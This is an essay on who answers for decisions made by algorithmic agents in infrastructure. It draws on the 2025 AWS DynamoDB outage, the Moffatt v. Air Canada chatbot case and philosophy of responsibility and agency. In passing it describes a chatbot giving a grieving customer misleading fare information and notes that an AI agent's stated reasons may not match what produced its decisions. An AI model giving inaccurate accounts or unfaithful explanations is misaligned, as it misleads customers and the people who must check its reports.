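# Algorithmic agents in infrastructure: who answers for their decisions and how they can be overseen and challenged

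## How algorithms act inside infrastructure

Software now makes many of the routine decisions that keep large technical systems running. It changes the price of an airline seat, raises a power station's output slightly, holds a traffic light on red a few seconds longer, and chooses which computer handles a request for a web page. Most of these decisions are tiny, and they come too fast for anyone to approve each one. The people who depend on them usually learn of them only when something breaks.

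In the ordinary sense, an algorithm is a fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs. In *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, the sociologist Schinkel (2023) proposes studying algorithms together with the data centres, cables, standards, maintenance work and commercial interests that surround them. This seems right, at least for questions of responsibility, because the same rule can be harmless in one setting and do great damage in another. A good example is a failure at Amazon in October 2025, which the company has described in unusual detail.

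### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and databases to other organisations. The research firm Gartner estimated that it held 38 percent of the market for cloud infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Here's what experts say the Amazon Web Services outage reveals*. Its oldest and largest hub, in Northern Virginia, hosts DynamoDB, a database that customers and many other AWS services rely on.

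Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it needs a numerical address, which it gets by looking up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS). DynamoDB's name leads to hundreds of load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among many machines. The correct set of addresses changes throughout the day as machines fail, traffic shifts and AWS adds capacity. Services of this size maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, and AWS uses software to update them.

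That software has two parts. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan for each of DynamoDB's endpoints, the names at which customers reach the service. Each plan lists which load balancers should receive traffic and in what proportions. The Enactor carries out the plan by editing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in three separate groups of data centres. They do the same work without communicating with one another, so if one site goes down, the other two carry on. Each Enactor must lock an endpoint before editing its records, to keep two from editing them at once. If the endpoint is already locked, the Enactor waits and tries again.

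Late on 19 October the following happened:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force (it was), and began to work through the endpoints.
2. It fell far behind. The Planner meanwhile kept writing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newest plans, ran quickly through all the endpoints, and then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans many generations older than the one just applied.
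4. At about the same moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and installed its old plan there, over the newer one. It had checked the plan's age once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
5. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. All the addresses for the endpoint disappeared with it.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when independent processes finish in a particular order. AWS's written account attributes the slow Enactor's lateness to "unusually high delays" but does not explain them. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Howard said the three Enactors normally fail to acquire locks about equally often. This time one failed several times in a row, and the wait after each failure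 put it further behind.

The Planner was still producing good plans, but the next update could not fix the problem. Each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, in case engineers wanted to go back, and AWS had designed the system so that either both changes took effect or neither did. There was now no plan to point to, and the code didn't handle that case, so every further update failed and people had to step in.

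From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia received a valid but empty reply. The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One indicated the cause, but by Howard's account the engineers took fifteen minutes to find it. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed the tired engineers down, and many of the repair tools relied on a working Enactor. The engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by hand by 2:25. Stored copies of the empty reply took up to another fifteen minutes to expire.

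By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers. EC2 uses manager programs that must check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and the check-in depends on DynamoDB. For two and a half hours the leases gradually ran out. Virtual computers already in use kept working, but new ones would not start. When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the longer queue caused more failures. This is feedback, in which a process's result becomes its input, and here it made the problem worse. AWS had no established procedure for the situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected managers, and by 5:28 the leases were back.

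A second loop formed around the load balancers. New virtual computers were coming into service before their network settings had reached them, so the software that tests machines for faults sometimes failed healthy ones. It withdrew them, passed them on the next test, and put them back. This switching overloaded the testing software and delayed its tests, and the delays set off an automatic safety response that removed more working capacity. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning the safety response off. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began, although it did not finish restoring some customers' data warehouses until the early morning of 21 October.

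Outside AWS, the outage looked like many unrelated failures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Downdetector, a website that gathers fault reports from users, counted over 11 million reports at more than 2,500 companies. Snapchat, the game Roblox, the online broker Robinhood, the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own Ring doorbells all had trouble. The technology company Ookla later put the total number of reports above 17 million, a figure that TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) repeats. Craig Shue, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, told CBS News that many customers may not have known that a service they used relied on AWS. CyberCube, a firm that analyses cyber risk, gave a preliminary cost estimate of $38 million to $581 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*.

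AWS's most drastic step was to switch off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, including in regions where nothing had gone wrong. It had done so by 5:38 a.m. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard explains that the team knew it was dealing with a race condition but did not yet know which one, and the same software was running everywhere. AWS might not be able to add capacity while the records were frozen, but it judged this tolerable for a while. It had a validated fix on 22 October and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October.

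AWS was right to automate the job. Nobody could keep that many records current by hand, and the automation had a good history. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability at 99.84 percent over the preceding year and 99.95 percent over five. The one-year figure equals about fourteen hours of downtime, roughly the length of this single outage.

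### Agents, operators and complex systems

An agent, in the broadest sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal. An Enactor fits this definition because it reads the latest plan and edits the records until they match it, though software this simple might fail stricter tests of agency. It is also an *algorithmic agent*, meaning software that selects and carries out actions inside a larger system without a person approving each one. The *operator* of an algorithmic agent is the organisation that runs it and could stop it. In this case, the operator was AWS.

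Each component followed its rule that night. The slow Enactor had made its check and kept retrying until it got through, the fast one applied a newer plan, and the clean-up routine removed a plan that was many generations old. The record emptied because of the order in which these rules took effect, though no rule called for emptying it. The hours of trouble that followed came largely from feedback loops among services that had nothing to do with DNS plans. Such a system is *complex* in the sense that its parts affect one another through feedback, and nobody can work out its behaviour from any one part alone.

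No person chose the outcome either. Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that discussed Howard's talk, points out that the three Enactors, the lock, the clean-up routine, the all-or-nothing update and the rollback pointer were all meant to make the service more reliable. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that small changes made after the original design had introduced the fault, so even a perfect review of that design would not have caught it.

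However, the accident was possible because of choices people made. Howard says the team could have extended one lock to cover several endpoints but decided against it to keep the system simple. The team also had mathematical models of many other parts of DynamoDB, but not of this one. It is fair to ask AWS whether those decisions were reasonable. The logs helped engineers work out what had happened and in what order, but they do not record reasons. An Enactor cannot explain why it checks a plan's age only once, nor can it apologise or compensate anyone.

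AWS could do these things, and it did some of them. It apologised, published an account, and listed the changes it would make. After talking with customers, Howard's team realised that "unusual delays" was too vague, and he replaced it with the explanation about locks. The British government also went to the company. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan says that officials had been in contact with AWS throughout the outage to understand the situation and make sure that recovery was under way.

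A *social agent* is a person or organisation that can give reasons on request and can change course or make amends. (The literature also uses the term for chatbots and companion robots, but "conversational systems" is a safer name for those, since a program that talks about its conduct may be unable to do anything about it.) How capable an organisation must be to count is debatable, but AWS clearly qualifies because it understood its system well enough to explain the fault and had the power to switch the system off.

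### Where else such software acts

Algorithms also make decisions in infrastructure other than cloud computing. In financial markets, trading programs read prices and place or cancel orders within fractions of a second, largely in response to orders from other programs. Retailers use software that adjusts their prices according to competitors' prices, stock and demand. When competitors do the same, the programs respond to each other's prices. Control software on electricity grids adjusts generators' output every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. Protective devices disconnect a line when its current passes a limit, which shifts the load onto other lines. Traffic signals lengthen or shorten green phases according to what road sensors detect.

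Other uses affect individuals more directly. Benefit agencies use software to calculate entitlements and select claims for investigation, and in some systems it can reduce or stop a payment before an official has looked at the file. Social media companies and search engines use ranking software to decide which posts, videos and pages come first, and so which ones most people never see. These are *consequential decisions*, meaning choices among possible actions that change someone's money, safety, rights, opportunities or access to a service. They are also much harder to notice than a doorbell that has stopped working. Someone whose claim the software has marked as suspicious, or whose shop has dropped to the fourth page of the search results, may see no sign that a decision was made.

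The newest group consists of *AI agents*, algorithmic agents built on large AI models that plan a series of steps and use tools such as a code editor, a browser or an email account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage. AWS's engineers could compare the Enactors' code with a model of what it was supposed to do and find the discrepancy, but an AI agent's behaviour comes mostly from training, so there is no comparable set of written rules to consult when explaining what it did.

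The use of AI agents grew very quickly in 2026. On GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposals to change a program) in September began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these figures from the company's annual report and gives the September total as 110 million, about six times the number in March. A person may still read a proposal before it takes effect, so these figures are weak evidence of how many changes went through unreviewed, and they do not measure the proposals' quality. Outside software development, use has spread less evenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40 percent of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling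 up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22 percent.

One question wherever such software acts is who can answer for what it does. This was easy to answer for the October outage, because a single company had designed the software, ran it and could stop it. It is harder when the programs belong to competing firms, or when an agency has bought its software from a supplier and cannot explain it.

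An explanation is of little use unless there are records to check it against, it comes while the harm can still be repaired, and whoever receives it has the power to demand a change. AWS did well on records, but much of the rest was at its own discretion. Surfing Complexity praised Amazon's leadership for approving such a detailed talk, which suggests that it could have declined. In Britain, the Treasury had had the power since January 2025 to designate suppliers such as AWS as critical to the financial sector and hold them to resilience standards. It had not designated AWS when the outage came, and Computer Weekly (2025) reported that Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, had written to a minister to ask why.

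## Who can be asked to answer for a decision

After the October outage, AWS's customers and the British government took their questions to the company. Questioning an Enactor would have been absurd. The reason needs explaining because newer software can reply to a complaint in polite, fluent English, which makes the absurdity less obvious.

A social agent is anything with three abilities. It can understand that someone is asking it to justify or change its conduct. It can answer, either by giving the reasons it acted on or by admitting that it had no good ones. And it can act on the outcome, for instance by reversing a decision, rewriting a rule or paying compensation. At present only people and organisations have these abilities, but being one is not a further condition, because that would exclude software by definition, whatever its abilities.

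Whoever answers for a decision must have these abilities and also a connection to the decision, perhaps through designing the software, choosing to run it, or having the power to stop it. The British Treasury is a social agent, but it has no such connection to an Enactor, so nobody would ask it why the Enactor checks a plan's age only once.

The case for taking ethical and political questions elsewhere than to software can be put in four steps:

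1. An ethical or political question asks someone for reasons or for a change of conduct.
2. Only something that can understand the request, answer it and act on the answer can be the addressee of such a question.
3. The algorithmic agents now at work in infrastructure cannot do all of this.
4. So the question must go to the people and organisations behind them.

### Resentment and moral address

The argument adapts an older one about blame, which goes back to a lecture on free will by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) looked at how people react to one another instead of asking whether they are really free. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but contempt arouses a resentment that an accident does not. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses "reactive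 attitudes". They rest on a demand that other people show us a reasonable degree of goodwill.

Resentment towards someone who has hurt us can fade for two different reasons. We may learn that he didn't know, or that somebody pushed him. These are excuses, and we could still resent him on another occasion. Or we may learn that he is a small child, or so ill that he has lost touch with reality. Philosophers call this an exemption, because it partly or wholly excludes him from such reactions. We then tend to adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. You can fight or even negotiate with someone you see entirely in this way, but Strawson held that you can only pretend to reason with him.

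AWS's engineers took the objective attitude to the Enactors, which they switched off, studied and repaired. The company's explanation that one Enactor had repeatedly failed to acquire a lock was a diagnosis of the software. It could excuse only AWS, and only if AWS could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. But Strawson pointed out that we can also take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, as a matter of policy or for relief from the strain of dealing with them. So managing something as an object does not prove that people could not have reasoned with it.

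Strawson said little about why children and the gravely ill are exempt. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Gary Watson explained it by treating blame as a kind of moral address, which makes a demand of someone and has no point if that person cannot understand the demand. Stephen Darwall developed a related idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If I tell you to take your foot off mine, I am claiming the authority to demand it, and you have to be able to recognise that authority and move your foot for that reason, not because I shoved you.

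Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out the reasoning these accounts share. Anyone open to blame must be open to being addressed, and so must be capable of the response the address calls for. Macnamara's example is a parent who tells her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and does it for them, the demand has failed even though the rooms are clean. Blame calls for the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault, normally by feeling guilty, apologising and making amends.

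### Testing the argument

Many ethical questions are not addressed to anyone. Someone can ask whether a search engine treats small shops fairly and find out by studying its rankings. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, gives the example of a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to some users at random. It is less just than a network that treats everybody equally, and one can see this without asking anyone. The opening step of the argument is therefore true only of questions that call for an answer from someone. This limit matters little, because once people have decided that a ranking is unfair, they will want someone to explain why it is that way and whether it will change.

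The claim that an addressee must be able to respond has drawn more criticism, mostly from philosophers writing about blame. T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their blame to themselves, so blame cannot be essentially a form of communication. Macnamara replies that a message is a message even before anyone sends it, like a "No Trespassing" sign still in the garage. Even if Scanlon is right about blame, his objection has little force against questions, because someone who wants an answer has to ask.

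Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith raise a harder problem. Talbert notes that people sometimes protest against a wrong simply to affirm their own standing, with no hope of converting the wrongdoer. In Smith's example, people who condemn long-dead slaveholders seek acknowledgement from the living. Both seem right, so a person can sensibly protest against an automated decision without supposing that the software will repent. But if the protester wants a reply from anyone, it is from other people, who are the ones to ask under the argument anyway.

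On Watson's account, as Wallace puts the problem, extreme evil would exempt a person from responsibility, because someone wicked enough may be unable to respond to any moral demand. An organisation that has stopped responding to such demands should not be exempt on the same grounds, because refusing to respond is different from being unable to. The two are very hard to tell apart in a person, but usually easier in a company. A company that ignores letters still employs people who can read them, and if nobody there has the authority to deal with complaints, it can appoint someone, or a court or regulator can order it to.

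The greatest difficulty is guilt, because Macnamara concludes that only a being capable of feeling it can give the response that blame is meant to draw. AWS's Enactors would fail this standard, but so would AWS, since a company has no feelings apart from those of its staff. The definition of a social agent requires only an honest answer, a change of conduct and amends. (Macnamara notes that someone might defend a less demanding response of this general sort, but had not found anyone who did.) This lower standard seems right for infrastructure. Someone who has lost money through a bad decision will usually want an explanation, the money back and some assurance that it won't happen again, and an organisation without feelings can provide all three. However, the lower standard also gives no grounds for excluding software because it lacks feelings.

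If software cannot answer for a decision, it does not follow that somebody else can. The designer may have retired, the operator may have bought the system in good faith, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. Even then, as long as the program has an operator, people can ask the operator, once the harm is known, whether it intends to keep running the program, and why.

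### Companies as social agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it can be right to hold a group responsible as well as its members. They set three conditions, which apply equally to individuals. The group must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. AWS met these conditions when it decided how its Enactors would lock endpoints. The choice affected the reliability of a service used by thousands of organisations, AWS employed engineers who could assess the risk, and it could have built the system differently.

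List and Pettit use cases like the following to argue that "AWS decided" is more than shorthand for what certain employees decided. Three managers must decide whether to install a software update tonight. Company policy is to install an update immediately only if it is both tested and urgent.

| | Is it tested? | Is it urgent? | Install it tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
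| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote separately on whether the update is tested and whether it is urgent, then apply the policy to the results, the company installs the update even though two of the three think it shouldn't. Asking each manager privately would not reveal why the company acted, since B and C would say they were against it. The company acted because, by its own procedure, it had judged the update to be tested and urgent. Someone has to be able to state that reason for the company and defend it, or admit that the procedure was a bad one.

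In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) allow that an organised group of agents may also be an agent in its own right. Brey disagrees. He reserves moral agency for rational adult humans and sees organisations as larger structures made up of people and things. On either view, someone other than the software is asked to answer for the decision. But holding the company answerable has practical advantages. It can still owe an explanation after everyone who worked on the system has left, and it can pay for damage far beyond any engineer's means.

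A social agent, then, need not be a human being, though it is much less clear that it could function without any. AWS understands a complaint only because its employees do, and they also write its replies. If a company replaced all its employees with software, it might still own property and owe debts, but whether anybody could reason with it would depend on what the software could do.

Symons and Abumusab (2024) note in *Social Agency for Artifacts* that List has extended the comparison, arguing that AI systems are agents by drawing parallels with groups. If meetings and votes can produce judgements that belong to no single person, perhaps a trained network can too. This is a serious argument, and the example of the corporation cannot by itself refute it, because corporations show that an agent does not need human form.

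### Giving software a larger role

Several philosophers think that a sharp division between people, who can answer for decisions, and things, which can't, leaves out too much. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), are willing to call some software a moral agent. Whether a program qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", their term for the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Symons and Abumusab give the example of wine, where a taster considers one set of features and a buyer considers others, such as the maker, the vintage and the price. At a given level, Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. An Enactor would probably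 not qualify as an agent, since it never alters its own rules. A program that learns from experience could qualify, at least for an observer who does not see the fixed code that governs the learning.

Floridi and Sanders's claim that programs can be moral agents is less of a challenge than it sounds because, as Brey points out, they drop responsibility from the definition. For a program that does harm they recommend repair, isolation or deletion. Strawson would call these forms of treatment, and people have to decide on them. "Moral agent" is a misleading name for something that nobody can blame, but the proposal is useful because it lets investigators identify a program as the source of a harm before they have found a person at fault.

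Deborah Johnson stays closer to ordinary usage. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), she argues that computers have no intentions of their own but are not morally neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users put those purposes into effect. In an earlier paper with Thomas Powers, which Brey discusses, Johnson did call artefacts agents, but placed responsibility with the people whose intentions they carry. A speed bump, for example, slows cars because somebody intended it to, whereas a pothole does so by accident. Brey accepts this contrast but insists that only the designers and traffic authorities have the intention.

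Tracing purposes back to designers works well for speed bumps and fairly well for Enactors. It works less well for an AI agent, because its training may have led it to do something that no one intended. One can then ask the developer why it released a system whose behaviour it could not predict, rather than why it wanted that behaviour.

Brey suggests calling anything that helps to determine a morally important outcome a "moral factor", whether it is a person, an artefact or a natural object. A factor can work for or against a moral principle, by design or by accident. On the night of the outage, AWS's clean-up routine was an accidental factor against reliability. People can redesign or remove such a routine, but they can't argue with it as they could with a person. This seems the most useful vocabulary on offer, because it lets an investigator write that a routine did the damage without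 implying that the routine owes anybody an explanation.

Symons and Abumusab object to setting a threshold for agency, a list of human-like capacities that something must have before it counts as an agent. They prefer to distinguish kinds and degrees of agency. On the minimal account they favour, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is itself a source of activity, and adjusts that activity to norms. Chatbots qualify, in their view, because they shape conversations according to built-in rules and social expectations. "Social agency" here means the capacity to intervene in friendships, sales, politics and other parts of social life. A chatbot can have a great deal of social agency and still be unable to answer for those interventions. Symons and Abumusab take no position on whether chatbots are moral agents.

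Symons and Abumusab's best examples come from driving. Anti-lock brakes apply and release pressure faster than a driver can notice, so it would be unreasonable to ask her about each pulse. A self-driving system may cope well on a motorway but badly on a narrow street in Lisbon, where pedestrians expect cars to pull close to the pavement, or even onto it, to let an ambulance through. After an accident, investigators need to know which decisions the car made before they can divide the blame between driver and developer. This is correct, and it supports the argument from address, because knowing what the software did is often the only way to find out whom to ask. They also grant that moral responsibility works more like a threshold that something either meets or does not.

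Hayles (2022), in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, argues that most work in developed countries is now done by "cognitive assemblages" of humans, nonhumans and computational media, with cognition, agency and intentionality distributed among them rather than located in an individual agent. This is a persuasive description of how the October outage came about. It is less helpful to somebody who has lost a benefit payment, because they can complain only to a part of the assemblage that is able to reply. The idea can still broaden their complaint, because an agency that has arranged its staff, software and procedures badly should answer for the whole arrangement, even if no single act within it was wrong.

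Hayles also asks whether computational agents might deserve ethical consideration. That question is separate from whether they can answer for their decisions, since a baby deserves ethical consideration but cannot answer for anything.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption, which they find in Symons and Abumusab and in much AI research, that agency is a property an individual thing has to some degree. They regard agency as a status that people attribute to one another and to things, and that varies with the observer and the legal setting. They also warn that talk of increasingly "agentic" models suits companies that want the model to be blamed. They are right that inspecting a program alone cannot settle whether it can make amends, since this depends on permissions, bank accounts and the law. But attribution is not sufficient, because an airline's customers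 would be no closer to a refund if they all believed its chatbot was answerable.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to the exchange quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of about $1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

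Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline says it also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

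The claim that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity, which press accounts often attribute to the airline, was the tribunal's paraphrase of its argument. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was suggesting this "in effect", and called it a remarkable submission. The argument as the decision reports it was broader. It seems to have covered human staff as well, and the airline did not explain it. Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of its site against another. He ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

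The decision carries little weight as legal authority. In an email discussion among law academics, Daly (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) noted that an employee had represented the airline and that it was unclear whether the employee had any legal training. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had in mind defamation cases in which courts had declined to hold Google responsible for automated search results. But Kelvin Low thought the central point must be correct, that a company may use any technology it likes to make statements to customers and should expect to be liable if they are false.

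The case is more useful as an illustration of what answering for a decision requires. The chatbot could answer a question with a relevant, well-formed reply. When confronted with the contradiction, the employee acknowledged the fault and said a correction was coming. Only the company could make amends, and it did so only after it was ordered to.

Neither a call-centre worker nor a chatbot can rewrite fare rules or approve every refund, but the worker can answer for her own part. She can say that she misread the policy, refuse to repeat something she now knows to be false, and take the matter to a manager. The airline must still answer for the policy. The danger of a conversational system is that customers may mistake it for someone like her and think they have complained to the company when no one there has heard of the problem.

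### AI agents that give reasons

Suppose an airline replaces its chatbot with an AI agent. The agent looks up the fare rules, issues refunds up to a limit, and explains a refusal when a customer asks. If the customer objects, it reconsiders and sometimes reverses the decision. This looks much more like answering for a decision. Brey anticipated such systems and suggested calling them "quasi-moral agents", because they could explain their moral deliberations and accept comments on them, but would lack free will and the capacity to feel blame or praise.

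In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need in order to take part in accountability, rather than only being something that people account for. They follow a common division of the process into phases, in which one party gives information about its conduct, the two debate it, and the other party reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. Such software would need to work out what it is obliged to account for, decide beforehand what information to keep, and handle the debate. The paper is a research agenda that sketches only some initial solutions, but it is a good guide to what one should ask of the airline's agent.

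An AI agent of 2026 can read a complaint, identify the rule at issue and respond to the objection, which for most practical purposes amounts to understanding the request. Some philosophers would say that the agent does not appreciate why it is wrong to mislead a grieving customer. They may be right, but a standard that requires this appreciation to be felt would also exclude companies, unless their employees' feelings count as the company's own. Anyone who accepts companies as social agents therefore needs a different reason to exclude the AI agent.

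*Answering.* Whether an agent can give its reasons is more open to doubt, though evidence could reduce that doubt. A language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what produced the decision. People also rationalise, so investigators compare their accounts with letters, minutes and colleagues' memories. Software can be checked in a similar way. If the agent's stated reason for refusing a refund was that the application came late, the airline can run the same case again with an earlier date. If the agent still refuses, lateness was probably not the reason, or not the only one. If an agent's explanations regularly passed such checks, there would be good grounds for accepting them as its reasons.

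*Acting on the answer.* Present AI agents are least able to meet this requirement. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that people expect from an accountability process: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating for the harm, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The airline's agent can correct some errors by reissuing a ticket. It can pay compensation only with the airline's money and within limits the airline has set. A sanction would fall on the airline or amount to reconfiguring the agent, which is again treatment. The agent also cannot guarantee much about the future. A company's promise can still bind the company after the manager who made it has left, but the agent's promise is lost if the airline changes its instructions or replaces the model. This could happen tomorrow, even if the agent keeps a note of the complaint.

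In List and Pettit's terms, the airline's agent lacks control over the choices that matter most. Chai and Railton similarly observe that, for now, humans mostly set AI agents' goals and the agents are free to choose the intermediate steps. The airline's agent can therefore explain why a claim failed under the rule, but it did not choose the rule and cannot repeal it.

These limits come largely from how operators set up their agents, and operators could loosen them, for example by giving an agent its own budget, a permanent memory and the authority to revise policy. The remaining obstacle would be mainly legal, because no promise or debt would be the agent's own unless the law recognised it as a person, though some doubt about its explanations might also remain. Even if an agent passed every test, its operator would still have to answer for using it. When an employee makes a mistake, a customer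 can ask the employee why she did it and the company why it gave her the job. Similarly, an airline that put a fully answerable AI agent in charge of refunds would still have to explain that decision.

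## When an algorithm is an agent and its decisions go unobserved

An AI agent that handles an airline's refunds and an Enactor that edits AWS's address records both act without anyone approving each step, but they would respond differently if their actions stopped having the usual effect. If the refund tool began charging customers instead of paying them, the AI agent would probably stop using it once it detected the charges. An Enactor would keep editing records the same way, whatever the edits did.

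Both are agents in the broad sense, which is close to the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. *What rules?* (2021), an article on the governance of AI, builds on this definition because it fits systems of any complexity. But the definition also groups people, trading programs and thermostats together, and it doesn't distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that only happens to serve someone else's goal.

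### Tools, rules and algorithmic agents

Suppose a shop's policy is to charge 2 percent less than its cheapest competitor. On paper, this is a fixed rule that doesn't change any prices by itself. If a manager uses a spreadsheet to calculate the prices and reviews them before changing any, the spreadsheet is a tool, because the manager still chooses each price. If the shop connects the calculation to its website so that prices change without anyone's approval, the program is an algorithmic agent.

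The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, so whether software is an agent doesn't depend on its sophistication. A few lines of code that post prices are an agent, while a weather model on a supercomputer is a tool as long as it only informs forecasters. A manager who accepts five hundred suggested prices with one click every morning has probably not selected any of them, so it seems more accurate to call the program that suggested them an agent too. It is still far from a social agent, which could explain the prices and refund a customer who overpaid.

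An agent can contain other agents. *What rules?* gives the example of a self-driving car, in which one component may tell pedestrians from plastic bags while another does the driving. If the car fails to brake and has an accident, investigators still need to know whether the fault lay in recognising the object or in responding to it.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that whether a machine has goals depends on how people can best predict what it will do. They can predict its behaviour from the laws of physics, or by assuming that it works as its makers designed it. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing how its circuits work. In the third method, which Dennett called the intentional stance, people treat the machine as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation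 and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

This works well for a chess program. Few people could predict its next move by tracing the code, but a good player who assumes that it wants to win and that it can see the threat to its queen will often guess right. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat in the same way, as something that believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer.

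Assuming that the chess program has beliefs and wants lets people make predictions they could not otherwise make in practice. The same assumption adds nothing for a lectern, which was Dennett's reply to the objection that this account would count too many things as agents. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there, and it would behave as predicted, but anyone could already predict that a heavy piece of furniture would stay put. The thermostat falls somewhere between the two, since its design predicts its behaviour just as well.

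The intentional stance is a good guide to how people may talk about software. An engineer can say that the slow Enactor "thought" its plan was still the newest, as shorthand for a check that had gone out of date, but this does not mean that anyone can ask the Enactor why it thought so. The stance is less useful for settling whether something is an agent, because its value depends on who is making the prediction. A rival trader may have to predict what a trading program will do by guessing at its aims, while the engineer who wrote it can read the code.

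### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for a test of agency that depends less on the observer. It starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act, and contrasts a firm with a rock. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

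Their definition follows from this contrast. A system's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into what it does. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter then reverses the odds, so the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to discover this. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way,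 it would learn to aim away from the cheese.

The formal version separates events, such as where the mouse ends up, from the mechanisms that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's policy changes. Further changes can reveal what the mouse is after. If getting the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse stood, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse must have a chance to learn of each change, because even a person will press the wrong switch if somebody has secretly rewired the switches.

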